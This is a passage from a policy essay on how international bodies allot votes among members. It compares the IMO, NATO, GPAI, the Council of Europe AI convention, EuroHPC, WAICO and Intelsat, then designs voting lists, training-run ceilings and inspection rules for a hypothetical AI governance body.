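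The committee instead agreed on the outline of a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes this text as weaker than the measures approved in 2025. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that negotiations in April 2027 will deal with it rather than the original framework. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote, saying that forcing through a result that damaged unity would make the rules harder to put into practice.

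MARPOL lets two-thirds of the parties decide so that they need not wait for everyone to agree, although a rule for world shipping is difficult to enforce if large states resent it. But a procedural motion needed only a simple majority, and states outside the annex could vote on it. The motion was formally only a delay, but it led to the end of the original text.

A new dispute about classification has also begun. Ship & Bunker reports that several delegations think any scheme with mandatory contributions falls outside Annex VI. If that view prevailed, supporters of an emissions charge might have to put it in a separate treaty, with different parties and perhaps a different voting rule.

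### Moving to a smaller room

NATO did the opposite in February 2003, moving a decision from its full membership to a subset. With a war in Iraq approaching, the United States wanted the alliance to plan the defence of Turkey, including surveillance aircraft and missile defences. NATO decides by consensus, so France, Germany and Belgium were able to block the planning in the North Atlantic Council, where all 19 members sat. They thought that starting it would mean treating war as inevitable while diplomacy continued. Turkey formally asked for consultations on 10 February, but the three still refused.

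On 16 February the other allies took the question to the Defence Planning Committee. France had no seat there because it had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Germany and Belgium dropped their objections, and the committee's 18 members agreed to begin planning.

The move had some justification, because the committee normally dealt with the integrated command, whose staff would do the planning, so the subject was within its remit. But France was still bound by the alliance's treaty to help Turkey if it was attacked, and the allies had treated the matter as one for the full Council until they failed to agree there. A change of forum looks much less principled when it follows a deadlock and removes an objector.

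The move also had a practical limit, because under consensus a smaller committee helps only if all the remaining objectors are outside it. If Belgium, which sat on the committee, had kept objecting, the move would have achieved nothing. NATO has no court where France could have challenged the change. France rejoined the integrated command in 2009, and NATO abolished the committee the following year.

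### Agreeing on the method in advance

Disputes over classification are hard to settle fairly once governments know which classification would help them. An organisation can reduce the problem by having its secretariat or a legal officer classify each item when it goes on the agenda. The officer should give reasons, which the Speaker of the Commons did not do. This is better than letting the participants decide, though an official who drafted the proposal may also want it to pass. The Commission is in that position whenever it chooses the legal basis for one of its own proposals.

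The rules also need a default for cases that remain in doubt. A vote of the whole membership is reasonable when participants are a large majority, as in the IMF, but it gives non-participants control over the subset's business when participants are a minority. A small subset would be safer if the officer's classification stood unless a larger majority, perhaps two-thirds of all members, overturned it.

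Procedural motions need a separate rule. Suppose 40 of an organisation's 100 members share a treaty, and all 40 want to amend it. The other 60 have no vote on the amendment, but if everyone can vote on adjournment, those 60 can postpone it at every meeting. Non-participants have an interest in the timetable because they share the rooms, interpreters and staff. They could therefore vote on breaks and on the order of business within a session, while only participants could vote on postponing their decision to a later session.

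Review is of little use unless it is quick. A ruling within weeks, with a later appeal to a court, would have helped Britain more than a judgment three years later. If members cannot agree in time whether a matter belongs to the subset, the chair could hold a single vote and count it two ways, once for all members and once for participants only, as the House of Commons did. If both counts give the same result, the classification does not affect the outcome. At the IMO in October 2025, a second count would at least have shown whether the parties to Annex VI wanted to wait.

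## How do existing and proposed AI bodies allot votes?

Most international bodies that deal with AI advise governments or help them cooperate, and few can bind them, so their founders wrote little about voting. The voting rules that do exist usually give each member one vote, whatever that member has agreed to do.

### A partnership wider than its host

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate group of governments. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. After talks about replacing that agreement, GPAI (2024) set out a plan for a merger with the OECD, including rules on membership, budget and decision-making. The plan was to go to GPAI's ministers for written approval.

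The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) formed a partnership in July 2024. According to the OECD, it began with 44 member countries and reached 46 in February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined. The members are the 38 OECD countries and eight others: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) puts all members "on an equal footing" and requires a consensus of the full membership to admit another. A single non-OECD member, such as Senegal, can therefore block a candidate that all 38 OECD members support.

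This equality applies only to the partnership's own business. The OECD's principles on AI, first adopted in 2019, are a recommendation of the OECD Council, where only the 38 OECD members vote. India, which chaired GPAI when the merger took place, has no vote on revising the principles, and neither does Brazil, which has formally adhered to them. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* explains that the EU takes part in GPAI under a protocol to the OECD's founding convention. The EU can speak on the OECD Council but cannot vote.

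Article 6 of the OECD's founding convention gives members an unusually simple way to accept only some commitments. The OECD adopts decisions and recommendations by mutual agreement, so a member can block one by voting against it. If a member abstains instead, the others can go ahead, and the measure applies to them but not to the abstainer. In the Council of the EU, by contrast, a state that abstains in a qualified majority vote is still bound by the law if it passes.

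Article 6 of the OECD Convention gives each member one vote and does not take it away from a member that abstained earlier. On its wording, a state could therefore stay out of a measure and later veto a change to it. This matters little for a recommendation, which is not binding, but it would matter a great deal for a binding limit on how companies train AI models.

### A convention with two levels of commitment

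The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a binding treaty that countries outside Europe can join. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026. The EU's ratification was not enough to bring the treaty into force, because that requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states.

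The convention, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), lets parties take on different commitments. Every party must apply the convention's principles to AI used by public authorities or by companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It states its choice in a declaration and can change it at any time without asking the other parties.

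The parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. For example, it might consider a recommendation on when companies must tell people that they are talking to a machine. A state that has applied the convention's principles to its companies would have to take the recommendation seriously, but a state that chose other measures could largely ignore it. The convention has no rule on whether the second state may vote, so it will have the same vote as the first unless the conference's rules of procedure provide otherwise.

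The convention also leaves open how many votes the EU will have. The parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If it gets them, the Commission would cast all 27 after coordinating a common position with the governments, according to the decision on EUR-Lex, which would give this caucusing a legal basis. In a statement recorded by the Council of the EU (2024), the Commission promised to consider "other appropriate courses of action" if the attempt to get 27 votes failed.

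The European Union's *Art. 25 Right to vote* (2025) collects several precedents, including a clause in the World Health Organization's 2025 pandemic agreement. But that clause gives a regional organisation only as many votes as it has member states that are parties to the agreement. Under the same wording, the EU would have no votes if it joined the AI convention and its member states did not, so it is asking for more than the usual rule allows.

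With 27 votes, the EU could outvote all the other parties combined as long as there were fewer than 27 of them. Under a two-thirds majority rule, it could pass a proposal alone against as many as 13 other parties and block one against as many as 53. The other parties therefore have reason to oppose giving the EU 27 votes, and any one of them can prevent it because the rules require consensus. The EU can likewise block rules that give it only one vote.

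Council of Europe member states that have not joined its AI convention will still vote on amendments to it. The Conference of the Parties gives its opinion on a proposed amendment, and the Committee of Ministers, which includes every member state, then decides whether to approve it. Only an approved text goes to the parties for acceptance. States outside the convention can therefore help block an amendment, but they cannot impose one, because it takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

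### Votes that follow money

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body that buys supercomputers with money from the EU and from participating states, which include some non-EU countries such as Norway and Türkiye. The EU holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board and can block any decision, but it cannot pass one alone. In decisions about the supercomputers, the participating states' votes are divided according to their contributions.

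If three states contributed €60 million, €30 million and €10 million to a machine and shared half the votes in proportion, they would have 30%, 15% and 5% of the total, and a state that paid nothing would have none. The accounts show who paid, so nobody has to rule on whether the machine "concerns" that state.

An EU amendment has since extended the undertaking's work to AI "gigafactories", computing centres for training the most advanced models. The Council of the EU expects each to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI centres EuroHPC already supports. The amendment requires one or more of the undertaking's other members to at least match extra EU money for a gigafactory. The undertaking selects the projects through joint procurement with authorities from participating states.

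According to a note from the Council of the EU, the amendment also adjusts the participating states' voting rights on gigafactories to fit these new tasks. The note also describes stronger safeguards for cases where companies and other bodies from non-participating states want to join a gigafactory consortium. Non-participants can therefore lose access as well as influence, which is a heavier penalty when the shared asset is scarce computing power than when it is a film fund.

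Weighting votes by contributions works well for a computing centre, because its costs are easy to count and its contributors bear most of them. It is a poor way to allot votes on safety rules, because a small state that contributes little may suffer as much as any other if a dangerous model escapes control.

### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and it now has a founding treaty with voting rules. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Twenty-nine states signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterwards, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)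 counted 38 founding members by November. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to GPAI.

The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua (2026), and Sputnik (2026) reported that the Russian government had accepted it less than two weeks later. Ratification by any third state would bring it into force.

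According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, all members sit on the treaty's Council, which needs two-thirds of them for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. These rules give the following minimums if nobody present abstains.

| Members of WAICO | Quorum | Votes needed at a bare quorum | Votes needed if all attend |
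|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras says a decision in an organisation of 29 members could pass with as few as 13 votes, but the minimum is 14, since 13 is only 65% of 20. He also warns that one vote could carry a decision in an organisation of three. This could happen only if just two members attended and one abstained. His broader concern is still sound, because if Brazil were the third state to ratify, China and Russia could outvote it on everything until other states joined.

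Each member counts equally under the two-thirds rule, regardless of how much it pays. The treaty bases contributions on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, in which richer countries generally pay more. WAICO can also take money from companies, individuals and outside governments, or earn it from cooperative projects, but the Council must approve outside contributions. All members can therefore vote on whether to accept a gift to a project, even if only a few of them take part in it.

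WAICO's tasks include aligning its members' AI rules and technical standards, and some members will probably want to go further than others. SESEC notes that the Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and a subset of members could use one of these. But neither SESEC nor Magliveras describes a rule that would reserve votes for the participating members, or a way to decline one programme and stay in the organisation. Magliveras describes a right to leave WAICO on at least a year's notice, but leaving would be a drastic response to a disagreement about one technical standard.

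### Two bodies without state votes

Governments have no votes on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, because its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write assessments rather than rules. The international network of national AI safety and security institutes is a voluntary forum for technical work such as joint testing and makes no decisions that bind its members.

### Intelsat as a model

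The voting rules in proposals for new bodies matter more, because some of these bodies would build the most powerful AI systems or forbid others to build them. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* is a rough survey by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It sorts the options by membership, scope, the distribution of votes, the majority required and special forms of representation such as permanent seats. The list does not include a separate rule for commitments that only some members share.

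In 2025 Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AI as capable as humans. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that it is a better model for AI than the Manhattan Project or CERN because such AI will have mainly commercial uses. They also think it shows that the United States can do better by sharing control of a strategic technology with its allies than by acting alone.

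Intelsat weighted votes by investment. Comsat, the company representing the United States, started with 61%. Major decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, which came to 73.5%. Nothing could pass without the Americans, but they had to persuade some of the others. Britain (8.4%) and France (6.1%) together were enough, while Britain and Canada (3.75%) fell just short.

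The permanent rules that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any one governor's vote at 40%. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight. Blocking a decision therefore took at least four governors, the same minimum as in a vote of all 27 EU states.

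Countries that stayed out of Intelsat could still pay to use its satellites. Members could build separate international systems, alone or in groups, provided they first consulted the other members about technical compatibility and economic harm. The other members could only make recommendations. Members set up regional systems this way, such as Eutelsat in Europe, without giving up their votes in Intelsat.

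Intelsat's rule on separate satellite networks would be the hardest part to copy. Intelsat lost some customers to a second network, but a second project to build very powerful AI could start a race or cause an accident that harms everyone. An AI version of Intelsat would probably need a stricter rule on separate projects, and its members would have to decide who votes on whether to permit them.

### A ban led by two powers

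The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues there published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The parties would track advanced chips to verify one another's compliance.

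An arrangement like this cannot easily accommodate members that accept only some commitments. A European film fund still works if half the Council of Europe stays out, but one country that tracks its chips and ignores the training limit could defeat the purpose of the draft. Outsiders are a problem for the same reason. Intelsat could treat non-members as customers, but Scher and colleagues would have the coalition keep advanced chips from states that refuse to join and, as a last resort, act against a state that tries to build superintelligence.

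Non-joiners would therefore bear some of the heaviest consequences of decisions they cannot vote on. The researchers would answer that everyone shares the risk of extinction, including people in countries that never agreed to take it. That is a serious argument for restraining outsiders, but a weaker one for denying them a hearing when the coalition sets the limits.

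## How could an AI body let members vote only on commitments they share?

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international body to oversee it (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Germany and Canada took part, but the United States did not (Hallas 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Governments that joined such a body would not all want the same things from it. Most could probably agree to report accidents. Fewer would let foreign inspectors count the chips in their data centres, and only a handful could pay to train a frontier model, one at the limit of what AI can do.

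### Thirty members and three commitments

A hypothetical AI body has 30 members, all of which report serious AI incidents to a common secretariat. Eighteen also let the body's inspectors check their advanced chips and data centres. Eight of those 18 run and pay for a joint project to train frontier models. Of the 22 members outside the project, ten accept inspection and twelve only report incidents.

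Each of the 30 members has one vote, and a proposal normally needs 55% of the votes. The project's managers want to start a training run ten times as large as their last one. If only the project's eight participants vote, the proposal needs five votes. If all members vote, it needs 17. A double majority like the one at the European Banking Authority (EBA) would require five of the eight participants and a simple majority of the non-participants, which is 12 of 22.

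| Votes in favour | Participants only | All members | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 participants, 8 outsiders | Passes | Fails with 16 | Fails |
| 8 participants, 10 outsiders | Passes | Passes with 18 | Fails |
| 3 participants, 15 outsiders | Fails | Passes with 18 | Fails |
| 5 participants, 12 outsiders | Passes | Passes with 17 | Passes |

The double majority is the strictest of the three rules. It requires at least 17 votes, including at least five from participants, so any proposal that passes under it would also pass under the other two.

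Participants-only voting leaves the decision to the states that pay, and no outsider can delay the run to win a concession on something else. But the eight participating states have no reason to consider the danger to anyone else. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes such dangers as global externalities, meaning harms to people who had no part in developing the AI.

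Suppose the run would earn the eight participants €80 billion, split equally, and its risks carry an expected loss of €120 billion, spread equally over all 30 members. Each participant gains €10 billion and bears €4 billion of the expected loss, so all eight vote yes. Each outsider bears €4 billion and gains nothing. The run leaves the members as a whole €40 billion worse off, yet participants-only voting approves it, while the other two rules stop it.

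Those two rules can also stop a worthwhile run. If better safety measures cut the expected loss to €30 billion, the members together gain €50 billion, but each outsider still loses €1 billion and has reason to vote no. Voting by all members would also let 17 outsiders order a run that all eight participants oppose and would have to fund. The double majority prevents that, but it lets any eleven outsiders block a run, however safe.

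The eight could win the outsiders' consent by sharing the gains. Covering the outsiders' losses would take €22 billion for the safer run, which the project can afford, and €88 billion for the dangerous one, which is more than that run would earn. Requiring outsiders' consent is therefore a fairly good test of a run, if the participants may pay for that consent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes reserving 10% of a project's equity for countries that keep to its rules. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) In the example, a tenth of the gains would be €8 billion, too little to cover the outsiders' losses even from the safer run.

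This reasoning works only for losses that money can compensate for. If the danger is that a model escapes control and kills people on a large scale, paying their governments beforehand does not compensate the victims. None of the three counts includes the roughly 160 states that never joined the body.

### Voters, seats and money

The body needs only one council, with a separate list of voters for each commitment, as the European Space Agency (ESA) has for its optional programmes. A state joins a list on the day its obligations under that commitment begin. With 18 states on the inspection list and eight on the project list, inspection rules need 10 votes and the project's ordinary business needs five.

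A treaty could create these lists through a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* describes how states first accept general obligations under such a convention and later spell them out in protocols. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose one for AI, with protocols that states negotiate and sign individually. An urgent safety protocol would not have to wait for agreement on how to share the economic benefits.

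The eight might want to weight votes on their own list by what each state pays, as Intelsat's members originally did. Those weights should apply only to votes within the project, since buying half the computers gives a state no special claim to decide what counts as a reportable incident.

All 30 members may attend and speak no matter which list is voting, as in the EU's enhanced cooperation. They also receive the papers early enough to object before the participants settle the plan.

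The project has its own budget, as ESA's programmes do, and members outside it owe nothing if it fails. This separation is essential because the sums are so large. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project by mid-sized powers other than the United States and China, and estimates that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. If eight participating states split that equally, each would pay about $2.6 billion. If all 30 members split it equally, the 22 outsiders would pay $15.1 billion in total. The project should also reimburse the secretariat for its staff and offices, as the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries does.

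An outsider could most easily apply pressure through the secretariat's own budget, as Hungary did with the Ukraine loan. The budget should therefore pass with the votes of two-thirds of the members, or 20 of 30. If the vote fails, last year's budget should continue so that incident reporting and inspections can carry on during the dispute. Similarly, when the EU's annual budget is late, the EU may spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

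### Admission, classification and a short list

A state should be able to join a list by meeting published criteria. The secretariat would check whether it meets them, much as the European Commission does for enhanced cooperation. *The Future of the AI Summit Series (2026)* suggests a restricted track for AI summits, with membership criteria that governments would review periodically. The factors it considers include technological capability, experience in AI governance and geographical diversity. These may suit a discussion among governments, but they are vague enough to justify rejecting almost any unwelcome applicant.

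Criteria for the training project should instead describe actions a state can take, such as accepting inspection, paying a share of the costs and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to a stated standard. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (2026)* contrasts institutions that admit states for their political values with China's new organisation, which would require only that they be sovereign. Criteria about conduct would admit a state with unpopular politics if it followed the rules, and exclude a friendly one that did not.

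A legal officer could label each agenda item with the members who may vote on it and give reasons. The International Monetary Fund's default, a vote of all members, would not suit a project that involves only eight of a body's 30 members. Requiring a two-thirds vote to overrule the officer would not protect those eight, because the 22 outsiders could supply the 20 votes needed on their own. A three-quarters vote would take 23, so at least one participant would have to agree. Either side could also appeal to an independent panel, which would have three weeks to rule.

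The last rule applies the EBA's double majority to a short list of decisions whose effects outsiders cannot escape. Forethought argues that an international project could get most of its benefits by giving countries other than the United States real influence over relatively few decisions. These include when to deploy a model, when to release the weights, and which constraints to place on the AI's values, for example so that it is not loyal to a single country.

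The size of a training run is not on that list, so a run like the one in the example would need only a simple majority of votes weighted by equity, and the United States would hold 52%. Decisions on the list would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so other founders could block the United States. Countries outside the project would have no vote in either case.

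Training belongs on the list because a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, for example if thieves copy the weights or it escapes control during testing. But if outsiders voted on every run, any eleven of them would have a regular opportunity to bargain. It would be better for them to vote on a ceiling. The eight would decide alone on runs below it, and both majorities would have to approve any run above it or any change to the ceiling itself. The founding treaty would set the first ceiling, before anybody knows which run it might stop.

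Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a similar scheme with four tiers of risk. States could regulate AI in the lowest tier as they liked, while systems in the second would need a licence that met common standards. Only an international laboratory could develop third-tier systems, and nobody could develop fourth-tier systems until safety methods improved. Where scientists disagree about the risk, they would use the most conservative estimates within a reasonable range.

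The ceiling needs a measure that works before training starts. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that governments often learn what a system can do only after training, so they use computing power as a stand-in. Belfield describes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a standard threshold for closer scrutiny, while Forethought's draft treaty would require members to seek approval above 10²⁷. Any fixed number becomes too high as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. Independent assessors should therefore be able to send a smaller run to a vote if they judge it as risky as one above the ceiling.

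### Four attempts to break the rules

Suppose a member that only reports incidents opposes the common budget until the project gives it free computing time. Its one vote would have no effect, and even eleven votes, enough to defeat the budget, would only keep last year's budget in force.

Refusing to pay is more dangerous. If the state contributes 20% of the budget, a reserve worth three months' spending would cover the gap for 15 months. Meanwhile, the state would lose its votes once it fell far enough behind on payments, as at ESA and CERN. When the reserve runs out, the other members must pay more or cut staff, so the treaty should cap each member's share well below 20%.

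Next, the eight agree on a common position before all 30 members vote. They need nine more votes to reach 17, so they cannot pass a measure alone as the euro states can in ECOFIN, but they could buy the votes. On the dangerous run described earlier, they stand to gain a total of €48 billion after subtracting their own share of the risk. If all members voted by the ordinary rule, the eight could pay nine outsiders slightly more than €4 billion each and keep almost €12 billion. The other 13 outsiders would bear expected losses totaling €52 billion.

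Under the double majority, the eight would need the votes of twelve outsiders, and paying for them would use up the entire gain. Other figures would change the margin, but buying more votes always costs more. Any payment should also go to all outsiders under a published formula, so that the eight cannot pick the twelve who would accept the least.

The 18 inspected states are a bigger danger to the rest than the eight are. If the 18 vote together, they can pass anything that needs 17 votes, including reporting duties that fall mainly on the other twelve. The double majority does not prevent this, because it applies only to the short list. Raising the threshold for new reporting duties to 20 would force the 18 to persuade at least two of the twelve.

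A third danger is a motion to adjourn, like the one that delayed the shipping rules at the International Maritime Organization. If such a motion needed only a simple majority of all members, 16 outsiders could postpone the project's business at every meeting.

Only members entitled to vote on a matter should therefore be able to postpone it beyond the session. Postponing the project's ordinary business would take five of the eight participating members. For decisions on the short list, eleven outsiders could demand one 60-day delay for a technical assessment, after which the vote must take place. They could still defeat the proposal, but only by voting against it openly.

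Finally, a state that refuses inspection might ask for the inspectors' reports, perhaps because it fears what a neighbour is building. It should get an immediate warning of any danger and a yearly summary. The full reports would show where other countries keep their most valuable computers and how they protect them, so a state should have to accept inspection itself before it can see those details. Belfield would go further and let only states with certified AI regulation import advanced chips.

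A state with no large data centres is a harder case. It could accept inspection without any burden, read the reports on everyone else, and vote on rules that inspectors would never apply on its territory. Excluding it would be unfair, since it may build a data centre later, so the better remedy is to limit what any government sees.

In one method Belfield describes, auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. They could keep these results confidential and tell the 18 governments only whether each state complied.

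With the changes that these cases suggest, the body would need the following votes.

| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary common business | All members | 17 of 30 |
| Common budget, new reporting duties | All members | 20 of 30 |
| Inspection rules | Inspected states | 10 of 18 |
| Project budget, training run below the ceiling | Project participants | 5 of 8 |
| Training run above the ceiling, change to the ceiling, release of weights | Participants and outsiders separately | 5 of 8 and 12 of 22 |
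| Overruling the legal officer | All members | 23 of 30 |

### Can members opt out of safety?

Safety may be indivisible, in which case no subset of members should decide on it alone. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a "legitimate and globally representative process" for all decisions on risks that all of humanity bears. Their proposed international laboratory could train a model above the licensing limit only if the potential global benefits justified it and a council, advised by a technical agency, authorised it. Opt-outs from inspection could also expose everyone to risk, because a company could move a dangerous training run to one of the twelve members that have no inspectors.

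This objection is convincing for limits on dangerous training, but much less so for the project. A state that declines to help pay for a computer doesn't make anyone less safe, but a ceiling that binds only eight states would be easy to avoid by training somewhere else. The ceiling should therefore bind all 30 states from the start, as a condition of membership, and nobody outside the project should be allowed to exceed it.

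Checking the twelve uninspected members would still be difficult. Belfield's restriction on chip imports would help, because a state that refused inspection would have few advanced chips for anyone to misuse. But losing those imports would harm a country with an AI industry so much that it would have little choice but to accept inspection.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group may adopt a safety protocol first, as long as the protocol eventually applies to every country. Until then, even a unanimous vote of the 30 would not be globally representative. The body could invite other governments to speak before it votes on the ceiling, but it could not claim their consent.

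### Can outsiders attend secret meetings?

The right to attend may be worth little if the project must keep most of its work secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with access to unreleased models from every leading laboratory would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Forethought lists weaker information security as a drawback of involving more governments. Abecassis and colleagues propose offering several levels of participation, from founding members to research partners, and taking national security into account.

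To vote on a training run, members need to know its size and purpose, its safety measures and the assessors' estimate of the risk. They do not need access to the model's code or weights. Technical secrets could go in an annex that only participants and security-cleared assessors may read. Non-participants should choose half of the assessors, since they would depend on the assessors for everything in the annex. *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues that trusted and confidential ways of checking claims about advanced AI could ease tensions between states.

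Governments can also share control over a model without being able to read it. Forethought suggests that, if technically feasible, each founding member hold part of the encrypted weights, so that two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can unlock the model. The outsiders' assessors could hold some of the parts.

These methods do not fully solve the problem. An assessor might discover a danger but be unable to explain it without revealing a secret, and the outsiders would then have to vote on trust. If too few of them trust the assessors, a run above the ceiling does not go ahead, which gives the eight a reason to disclose more.

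### Would the leading states join?

The states that lead in AI may prefer a body of their own, and several proposals would give them one. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, the executive council initially consists of the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Belfield proposes separate institutions for inspection, chip control and a US-led training project, alongside national regulation.

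Separate bodies have the advantage that nobody has to decide which list a matter belongs to, because each body has its own members. But the bodies would still depend on one another. In Belfield's plan, the inspection agency's verdict determines whether a country may buy advanced chips. A state could lose access to them under one treaty because of a judgement under another, and it might have no seat on the body where its competitors decide what to do with the chips they keep.

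Leading states also have something to gain from a common institution. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. If the United States wants other countries to rely on its safety tests, it has some reason to share control of those tests. AI companies are also asking for international action. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI wants an organisation that can coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed.

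Still, an American government seems very unlikely to let eleven outsiders block a training run that it mostly pays for. It might more realistically run its own project but accept the common ceiling and inspection. If both the United States and China refused even that, the body would achieve much less. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% in 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%, so inspectors barred from both countries would reach at most a tenth of it.

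### Would an undivided assembly be more legitimate?

All members of the European Parliament can vote even on laws that apply to only some member states, and an AI body could give its delegates the same right. This would end disputes about who may vote, and delegates might think more about the common interest if they shared responsibility for every decision. Cass-Beggs and colleagues come closest to making this case for AI. They argue that decisions which impose severe risks should represent the interests of everyone affected, and they propose that their council hold deliberative assemblies.

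The comparison with the European Parliament is weaker than it looks, because its members represent citizens, while delegates to the AI body would answer to governments. A delegate whose government pays nothing towards the project would not be held accountable at home if the project wasted its money. A vote of all members may also represent people unfairly. With one vote each, the 17 smallest members could outvote the other 13, even if those 13 had most of the population. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* rejects both one vote per country and one vote per person, and proposes giving each country in the coalition a fixed share of the votes.

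An undivided assembly could still have a limited role alongside the council. It might include members of national parliaments from all 30 states, and its consent could be required to change the ceiling or appoint the secretariat's head. It would question the project's managers in public but have no vote on the project's business, so the eight would keep control of their money.
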